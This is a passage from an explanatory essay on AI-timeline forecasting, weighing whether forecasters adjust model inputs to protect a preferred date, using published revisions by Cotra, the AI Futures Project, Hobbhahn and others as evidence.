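The published revisions are evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that forecasters choose their inputs to protect a date. If they did, they would tend to offset a change to one input with changes to others, and the date would stay about the same. But Cotra's median moved ten years earlier in two years. The AI Futures Project published a correction that moved the date in its best-known forecast up to five years later, then moved its dates earlier again during 2026. Hobbhahn's changes to Cotra's model all led to earlier dates, but he says he collected his disagreements first and would have published them even if they had led to later dates.

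The AI Futures forecasters also publish some of their adjustments, so readers can see how much of each date comes from the model and how much from the forecaster. In December 2025, the model gave late 2030 for the Automated Coder with Lifland's inputs, and he moved his median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. With Kokotajlo's inputs the model gave 2029, and he moved his median to 2030, even though he intuitively expected an earlier date than the model's.

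A weaker form of the charge, that a general change of mood could influence many inputs at once without anyone protecting a particular date, is harder to dismiss because forecasters read one another. Thresholds are the inputs most easily influenced in this way. For his aggressive scenario, Crox narrowed the automation gap from 6 orders of magnitude to 4.5, explaining that he wanted a lower threshold without assuming an implausible amount of automation in 2024. This is a fair way to build a scenario, and he was open about it, but he had no measurements that could have shown 4.5 to be wrong. Someone who wanted an earlier date from a main forecast could make the same change just as easily. Collecting inputs from people who don't know what dates those inputs imply, as the tournament in effect did, would make that much harder.
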